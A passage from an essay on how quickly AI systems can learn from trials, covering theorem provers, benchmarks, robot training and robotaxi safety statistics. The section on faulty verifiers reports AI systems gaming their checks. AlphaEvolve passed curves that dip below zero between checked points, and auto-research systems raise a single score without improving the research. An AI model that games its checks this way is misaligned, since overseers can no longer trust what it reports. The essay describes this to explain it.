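A computational physicist who writes as titotal disagreed in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He accepts that the first frames would teach an ideal reasoner a great deal, perhaps including that the world has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. But most of the bits after that would repeat what it already knows, and data can have many bits without being useful, as with a 400-megapixel photo taken with the lens cap on.

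A more basic problem is that different theories can predict the same pictures. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise. For two theories A and B,

odds after the data = odds before × P(data if A is true) / P(data if B is true)

If both theories give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. More intelligence doesn't help, because the reasoner has already calculated everything correctly.

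Newton's theory makes gravity weaker with distance from the Earth's centre. A rival theory might be that objects near the ground fall with constant acceleration. Over a fall of height *h*, the positions predicted by the two theories differ by about *h*²/3*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. For a fall of one metre this is 50 nanometres. If a webcam locates the apple to within a millimetre, the difference is 20,000 times smaller than the error. Averaging reduces random error by the square root of the number of measurements, so the reasoner would need 400 million falls to get the error down to the size of the difference. Even that assumes that nothing else, such as air resistance, consistently biases the results.

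titotal makes a similar argument about two apples side by side. According to Newton they attract each other, but with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a nanometre. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) On video the apples simply fall in parallel, and this looks like evidence against Newton. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in the 18th century, but he had to build an apparatus for it, with a heavy ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

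Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. It took photographs of starlight passing the Sun during an eclipse, and centuries of observing Mercury, whose orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts. titotal opens his post with pictures of an apple and some grass. Near the end he reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

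titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. He takes it to mean that the reasoner would find general relativity fairly likely, while Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be under consideration. One commenter argued that a brilliant mathematician might find Einstein's equations as natural as Newton's and so keep both in mind. Perhaps, but then the idea comes from the mathematics and not from the apple. titotal replied that Einstein's theory looks natural to people who already know about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, and they know about those from experiments.

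Another commenter pointed out that a theory of the picture needs more than the laws of physics. It also has to include a camera, on a planet where apples grow, and describing all this probably takes far more bits than describing the laws. Someone else guessed that a megabyte would be enough. Nobody in the discussion worked it out, so the number of frames an ideal reasoner would need remains unknown. But more frames of the same kind can't help it choose between theories that predict the same frames.

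Yudkowsky's side has a better argument about the number of experiments. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an unsigned article, suggests that people rarely get all the information they could from an experiment, and that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more evidence than noticing it. If a reasoner can narrow a field to 1,000 plausible theories, ten well-chosen experiments may be enough to find the right one. It could also avoid some experiments by looking for inventions that depend only on physics it already knows. Both approaches would save many trials if the reasoner can build the right instruments and knows which physics it can trust.

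The laws of physics are also an unusually good case for pure reasoning, because a few equations cover so much. Astronomers can detect a distant planet from a slight dimming of its star, as one of titotal's commenters noted, but they can't work out where its islands are. Many medical questions also depend on details that can't be worked out from general laws. A new drug may harm one patient in a thousand because of a gene variant that spread by accident, and a researcher who knew all of physics would still have to examine patients to find it.

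## Mathematics and software: where a computer can check the answer

A computer can check whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the earlier ones, so testing a proof doesn't require patients or laboratory equipment. A verifier is a program that automatically decides whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or the test suite that programmers run on new code. With a good verifier, an AI system can attempt a proof or a program thousands of times, almost as easily as AlphaZero played chess, and its failures harm nobody.

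### Learning to prove theorems

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem and then gives commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. If the goal is "P and Q", one tactic splits it in two, so the user can prove P and Q separately. When no goals are left, a small core program checks the complete proof.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game for one player. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a position as the known facts and remaining goals, and a move as a tactic. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a search similar to AlphaZero's looks ahead. The search can return to any earlier point in the proof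 because the software saves and restores positions exactly.

Every chess game starts from the same position, but a prover needs many different theorems to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. A wrong translation was still useful for practice, because it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The training loop has four steps:

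1. The system picks a statement, preferring new ones and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It chooses at random whether to ask for a proof or a disproof.
2. AlphaProof searches until it finds one that Lean accepts or runs out of computing time. Statements that it has recently failed on get more time.
3. The network trains on the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. The system discards failed attempts.
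4. Later searches use the improved network.

Unlike AlphaZero, the network started by learning from existing data. It trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs.

The main training loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days. AlphaZero's chess games took about 1,900 chip-days, on older chips, and required no supply of problems.

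For each of the hardest problems, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, and AlphaProof trains again on them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems this way, taking two to three days on each. Only five contestants solved one of those three. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arrangement.

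This extra practice takes a lot of computing. AlphaProof solved 44% of past Olympiad problems with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58% with 500 chip-days of practice, a thousand times as much. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and two that wrote Lean solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

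### Improving programs by their scores

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, works on questions that have better and worse answers. The user supplies a simple working program and a function that scores it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A language model receives some earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, scores it and adds it to a database, from which it draws examples for later proposals.

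AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. A method from 1969 uses 49. The new method was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also extend to larger matrices. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

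AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals from a language model, while its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe how the language model, which is expensive to run, writes a search program that then has perhaps 100 seconds to try as many as millions of candidate answers. They ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and setting one up usually took a few hours at most. On an easy problem, beating the best published result cost a few dollars in language-model fees.

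They also ran one problem with 2 to 20 parallel searches. More parallel searches found good answers sooner but used more language model calls in total, the same trade-off as in testing the coating.

AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 computer-hours evaluating one proposal. If that work isn't divided among many machines, AlphaEvolve can't build on the result for days. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score.

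### FrontierMath in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. A program checks the AI system's final answer, so the test doesn't require a proof.

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

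The problems changed before that last result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, which left 43. A perfect mathematician might therefore have lost marks on as many as 19 of the original problems. The corrections probably made high scores easier to reach, but they can't explain the rise from 5% to 38%, which happened before them.

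OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring before the update. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, so the access doesn't seem to have helped it.

The fast rise fits the idea that easy checking speeds up learning, but doesn't prove it, because developers also used more computing, data and money over the same period. Easy checking may itself attract investment, since developers can quickly see whether their work is succeeding. It also makes tests easier to build, so progress in mathematics is more visible than progress in managing a hospital. Separating these causes would require spending the same amount on similar tasks that differ only in how easy their answers are to check.

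Easy checking isn't enough on its own, because a system that almost never produces a right answer has little to learn from. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 of Erdős's open problems and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove each in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

### When the verifier is wrong

The FrontierMath errors show that even experts can write a faulty answer key. Software tests have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming tasks, and a system passes a task if its code passes the tests. OpenAI published this set in 2024, after programmers screened a larger one for unclear tasks and unfair tests.

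In February 2026 OpenAI published another audit, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 tasks it examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. As a result, a model that remembers the original solution can pass an unfair test that a new and equally good solution would fail.

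When attempts take little time and compute, wrongly accepting an answer can do more damage than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. In 10,000 attempts, it accepts about one right answer and ten wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then makes wrong answers more common by rewarding whatever produced the accepted ones.

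Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such faults. For example, if a problem requires a curve that never goes below zero but the verifier checks only a finite number of points, a curve that dips below zero between those points can get a high score without being valid. The researchers had to design their scoring carefully to prevent this. Such preparation can take months, even if checking an answer then takes seconds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions.

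Lean is much harder to fool, but it checks only the statement it receives. Before the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind's translation system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, but only a third of the combinatorics problems in the sample. Experts translated the 2024 competition problems by hand. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, the commentator Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the result proved is the one claimed, though he thought the solutions looked good so far.

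### One result a day

Even a perfect verifier can't check an attempt until it is finished. If a task takes a day, one copy of a system gets one result a day. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. In her model, the computing needed for training is proportional to this length, so a horizon of one day requires 86,400 times as much computing as a horizon of one second, other things being equal.

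The effective horizon can be shorter than the task, as with AlphaZero, whose search gave it something to learn from at every move, before the game ended. The horizon can also be longer than the task if results are so noisy that the learner needs many of them to notice an improvement. Cotra left open how well training on short tasks would prepare a model for long ones.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related argument about information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If the only feedback is pass or fail, an attempt with a chance *p* of success gives on average

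−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits.

Checking whether an attempt succeeded provides at most one bit of information on average, which happens when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% chance of success, it provides only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour. Ord estimates that a long reasoning problem takes 10,000 tokens or more, and that a programming task a person could do in one to two hours takes perhaps a million. The table adds two slower tasks.

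| Task | Time per attempt | Most bits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problem, 10,000 tokens | 100 seconds | 36 |
| Programming task, 1 million tokens | 2.8 hours | 0.36 |
| Experiment | 1 day | 0.04 |
| Project | 30 days | 0.001 |

Ord estimates that each token supplies about three bits in pretraining, so pretraining on the same 360,000 tokens would give about 1.1 million bits. A thousand copies of the model running the day-long experiment could get up to 1,000 bits a day, but they would complete only one round of experiments a day.

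Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on the available information, and that one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Partial scores can also supply more than one bit. A chemical experiment usually produces many measurements as well as a success or failure, and a learner can use those measurements by modeling them, as EfficientZero did with each new screen.

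So far, AI systems have managed longer tasks despite the small number of bits. Ord cites a result from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks of about 90 minutes with a 50% success rate. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. One likely reason is that a long task consists largely of short steps, which a model can learn from pretraining and from shorter tasks.

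Ord suspects that the drawback is instead narrower skills, with large gains where developers train and fewer elsewhere. He also thinks reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to scale. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

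### Experiments within AI research

AI research includes both very fast and very slow trials. A programmer can time a small piece of code in seconds. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

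Some AI systems now run the whole loop of proposing a change to a model, testing it and keeping what works. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, audited 21 of these systems and found that 17 used a single score to decide what to keep. This makes each round fast, but a system can raise its score without improving the research. For contrast, they describe Robin, which searches for new treatments and counts a candidate molecule as confirmed only after a laboratory has tested it. The laboratory test is a more independent check, but it takes laboratory time.

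Large training runs are slow even though they happen entirely inside computers. Testing whether a different design would have made AlphaProof better at full scale might take another 20 days on 4,000 chips. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first, but some ideas that help a small model don't help a large one.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asks its models to speed up a piece of AI training code. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, yet the company found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. Suppose that work of this kind takes up 20% of a project. Doing it 3 times faster shortens the project by about 13%, and doing it 52 times faster shortens it by about 20%, because the other 80% still takes as long as before. That 80% may include the large training runs. The results of economic models of AI improving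 AI depend heavily on how much of the work can be sped up in this way.

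## Robots: practice in simulation and practice on real machines

A robot arm can try to pick up a stapler in well under a minute. But it makes only one attempt at a time, its parts wear out, and somebody has to buy it and put objects in front of it. To get enough practice despite these limits, some developers run many real robots for months, while others train a policy on a simulated robot for thousands of years of simulated time and then move it to a real one.

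### Grasping farms

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google made about 800,000 attempts over two months to pick household and office objects out of metal bins. A neural network used a camera image to estimate the chance that a proposed movement would lead to a successful grasp. To score an attempt, the robot dropped whatever it was holding and compared pictures of the bin from before and after the drop. Staff only had to turn the system on and replace the objects.

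The robots began with random movements, which worked 10–30% of the time. The researchers updated the network four times, so the project had only about five rounds. In a test on new objects, the final version failed in 20 of 100 attempts, compared with a 35% failure rate for a hand-designed system.

The arms made about 13,000 attempts a day, or 950 to 2,200 per robot, depending on how many were running. Each of AlphaZero's chips finished about 23,500 chess games a day, so a robot was only 10 to 25 times slower than a chip. The bigger difference was that DeepMind had 5,000 chips and Google had at most 14 arms. AlphaZero played 800,000 games in about ten minutes, while the arms would have needed nine years for 44 million attempts. Each attempt also gave the network less to learn from, because a grasp produced only a single success or failure, while a chess game produced a training target at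 every move.

Levine and colleagues also trained the network on parts of the data. When the robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin, it failed 47.5% of the time with the first eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. Each doubling of the data removed a little over a quarter of the failures on average. At that rate, the same robots would need about 60 years to reach a 1% failure rate. This estimate is rough because the later data also came from longer and better attempts.

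A better learning method helped much more than 60 years of waiting would have. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used seven arms and 580,000 attempts from four months of experiments. Their network estimates the value of a movement from what happened next:

target = reward + *γ* × (estimated value of the best next movement)

Here *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot gets 1 for holding an object at the end and loses 0.05 for every step before that. If *γ* is 0.9 and the best next movement has an estimated value of 0.8, the target is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67. A movement that pushes a block away from its neighbours can therefore have a positive target, even though the grasp comes later.

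This calculation works for any recorded movement, whichever version of the policy chose it, so the researchers could keep using data from earlier experiments. With the old data alone, the robots succeeded in 87% of attempts on new objects. After 28,000 more attempts with the latest policy, they succeeded in 96%. So 5% more data removed more than two thirds of the failures, probably because the new attempts corrected the network's estimates where they were too optimistic.

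Each of the seven arms made an average of about 690 attempts per day over the four months. Kalashnikov and colleagues reported a total of about 800 robot hours, but that would mean one attempt every five seconds. This seems too fast for attempts of up to 20 movements, so the true total was probably higher.

### Thirteen thousand simulated years

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy to control a five-fingered robot hand as it solved the cube, without any practice on the real hand. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

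A policy that trains in one simulated world can come to depend on details that the simulation gets wrong. Domain randomisation can prevent this by varying properties such as friction, mass and appearance during training. The policy has to cope with all the variations, so it has a better chance of coping with the real world too. Without randomisation, the network that located the cube from camera images had an error in the cube's orientation of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

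If the variations are too small, they may not include the real world, and if they are too large, a beginner learns nothing. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

1. Training starts in a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. The program sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there.
3. If the policy does well on average, the program widens the range. If it does badly, the program narrows it.
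4. The policy keeps training on worlds from the current ranges, and the program goes on to test another property.

In the final ranges, cubes were 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres wide and weighed 36 to 158 grams, and gravity varied from about 60% to 140% of its real strength. Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and more than 29,000 processor cores, and added up to about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Google's 14 arms could have collected at most 2.3 years of practice in their two months.

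The researchers then gave each policy ten trials on the real hand:

| Training | How the hand tracked the cube's faces | Success with 15 face turns | Success with 26 face turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
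| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The hardest scrambles of a Rubik's Cube take 26 quarter turns to solve, and almost all scrambles take fewer. The percentages are imprecise, since two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Testing whether the plentiful simulated practice had worked still required trials on the real hand.

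The policy had a memory, and the varied training seems to have taught it to adjust to whichever world it was in. In simulated tests, it took about 1.6 seconds longer to turn the whole cube over the first time than it did later, when it averaged about four seconds. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then sped up again.

### Contact, soft materials and wear

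Simulating a cube is easy when it is falling but hard when fingers are gripping it. A fingertip a tenth of a millimetre from the cube exerts no force on it, but pushes it if moved slightly closer. Whether the cube then sticks or slips depends on friction, which a little dust or moisture can change. A tiny error in the simulator can therefore make the difference between a firm grip and a dropped cube.

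The Rubik's Cube has 26 outer pieces that press against one another and bend slightly. When Akkaya and colleagues modelled the pieces as perfect cubes, the simulated puzzle jammed too easily, so they trimmed the edges by 1.4 millimetres. They relied on randomisation to handle the remaining differences, rather than trying to match the real puzzle exactly.

Soft objects are harder still. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a shirt can bend almost anywhere, so describing its shape takes many more. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that fit a timing belt around pulleys and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The belt deforms unpredictably, and the whip moves so fast that its path depends on the air it compresses.

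A real robot also changes with use. Google's grippers were the same at first but had visibly different shapes by the end. When OpenAI's researchers reran an older policy for turning a block, it averaged 4.0 successes in a row, down from 18.8. They suspected that changes to the robot hand and the simulator were responsible. If the machine keeps changing, the simulation therefore has to be matched to it more than once.

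### Two hours with a human corrector

Luo and colleagues avoided the simulation gap by training on the real robot, and needed far fewer attempts than Google had. For each task, a person first spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect examples of success and failure. These are used to train a small network to tell the two apart. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises by itself, and the person takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. These corrections become less frequent as the robot improves.

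| Task | Practice | Success by imitation alone | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 test attempts. The imitation method generally had as much human help as the robots that practised. The exceptions were tasks such as Jenga, where corrections were impractical and it had more demonstrations instead. The robots that practised were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6.

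Without human demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on the three tasks where the researchers tried leaving out both. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it learned to flip an object in a pan every time, but it succeeded in 48% of memory-card attempts and never fitted the dashboard.

If each attempt to insert a memory card takes about ten seconds, the robot can make at most 540 attempts in 1.5 hours, roughly a thousandth of the number QT-Opt used. But QT-Opt learned to pick up objects it had never seen, while this robot learned to insert one kind of card into one kind of slot. That may be enough for a factory that makes the same product all year, but a household robot would need a new training session for almost every object it handled.

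Researchers still use this arrangement. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and has a person make corrections with the same kind of mouse. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human corrections with automatic ones. Its robot reached 100% success at least as quickly as Luo and colleagues' method on five of six tasks. If this works more widely, it would remove much of the labour from each session.

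### Learning on the job

Pretraining could reduce the practice needed for each new task, as it does for language models. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that computes movements from camera images and a written instruction. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but somebody has to produce robot demonstrations, and even 20,000 hours of them would take one person ten years of full-time work.

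The model then practises a particular task. People label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes step in to correct it. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, which makes it possible to judge individual movements:

advantage = rewards during the movement + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1, and the value is minus the number of steps remaining. If 100 steps remained before a movement that took ten steps, and 80 remain after it, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, which means the movement saved ten steps. The model trains on both good and bad movements, labeled as such, so failed attempts are useful too. When the robot is working, the model is given the label for good movements.

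Practice more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. A single round of practice often produced a large improvement. The company ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. These are the company's own tests, and halving the failures can still leave many. But the tasks involve liquids, cloth and cardboard, which are among the hardest things to simulate.

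Developers are also trying to train neural networks to act as simulators. Such a network, called a learned world model, predicts what will happen after an action, for example by generating the next frames of a video. A robot could practise inside these predictions, much as EfficientZero planned with its learned model of Atari games. The model might pick up how cloth folds without anyone writing the equations. But it is likely to be wrong about situations that are rare in its data, and video doesn't show how hard a finger is pressing. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) accept that world models are useful for training and planning. But they conclude that robotics has so far shown only that tasks are feasible under limited conditions, not that robots can work reliably unattended in open settings.

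### What a fleet can and can't make cheaper

The number of attempts leaves out much of the work of training a real robot, because the scene has to be reset between attempts. A chess program resets the board instantly, but after a robot inserts a memory card, the card has to be taken out again. Luo and colleagues counted an insertion as successful before the card locked into place, so that it would be easier to remove. For some tasks, a person reset the scene by hand before every attempt. Grasping suits large robot farms because the robot can drop the object back into the bin, though staff still changed QT-Opt's objects every four hours during the working day.

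Repairs add to the cost of practice on a real robot hand, whereas a simulated hand never needs them, however often it drops the cube. To reduce breakage, Akkaya and colleagues had to limit the force of each motor in the hand, and they redesigned parts to make the finger tendons last five to ten times longer.

Suppose a robot arm costs $50,000 and lasts five years, which is about $27 a day, and one technician at $200 a day looks after ten arms. At 1,333 attempts a day, each grasp would cost about 3.6 cents. Under the earlier assumption of one dollar per chip-hour, AlphaZero's 44 million games cost about $45,000, or a tenth of a cent each. The same number of grasps would cost about $1.6 million and take one arm 90 years. A thousand arms could finish in 33 days, but the cost per grasp would stay the same unless the arms got cheaper or needed less attention. If every arm needed its own human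 corrector, labour alone would cost 15 cents per grasp.

A fleet of robots collects more varied data than a single robot, and collects it faster. The cameras sit at slightly different angles and the grippers wear differently, so the data contains some of the variety that domain randomisation adds artificially. Levine and colleagues used these differences to train a network that worked without precise camera calibration.

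Practice could become very cheap if robots did it during paid work. Amin and colleagues' robot assembled boxes for use in a real factory, and a robot whose work already pays for its upkeep produces training data at little extra cost. But someone else has to pay for the practice until the robot is good enough for customers to want it, and paid work provides data only on the jobs customers give it. Each attempt at folding a shirt also still takes minutes, however many robots are folding at once.

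## Self-driving cars: counting failures that are rare

A self-driving taxi can practise while carrying paying passengers, but its mistakes can kill people. AlphaGo Zero's designers could compare two versions of their program with 400 games, because nearly every game gave them useful evidence. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death, so a thousand uneventful trips reveal almost nothing about whether a car is more or less deadly than a human driver.

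Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Six years later, its cars still haven't driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial of a machine fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, an engineer needs enough trials that a machine with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

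(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So if *n* trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. For example, if a lift makes 3,000 trips without jamming, we can be 95% confident that it jams less than once in 1,000 trips.

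In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars, with each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so to show that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. After one death the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and after three to about 710 million.

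This shows only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are better, the fleet needs

*n* = *λ*<sub>1</sub> × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*<sub>0</sub> − *λ*<sub>1</sub>))²

where *λ*<sub>0</sub> is the human death rate and *λ*<sub>1</sub> is the fleet's. The number 1.645 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% better, the answer is 11 billion miles. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles. For cars that are 5% better, the answer is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars.

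| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic because they were calculated as if the human rate were known and constant. The rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

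### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of a hundred cars, which was larger than any they knew of. Waymo now has nearly 4,000 cars, which together drive over 4 million miles a week and would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the company collected most of its driverless miles by running a taxi service, so passengers and everyone else on the road took part in the test. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving alone cannot prove safety before release still holds.

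By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records from the same areas. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. Because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it adjusts the human injury rate upwards.

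| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact, so they leave out any error in the comparison. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes.

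The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance.

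Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so their newness explains little of the difference.

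So the mileage is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average driver on city streets in these places. It doesn't show that they would do better than a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The cities get hardly any snow, so the record is weak evidence about how the cars drive in it. The record also doesn't apply to other companies' cars, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those because the companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

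### Too few miles to count deaths

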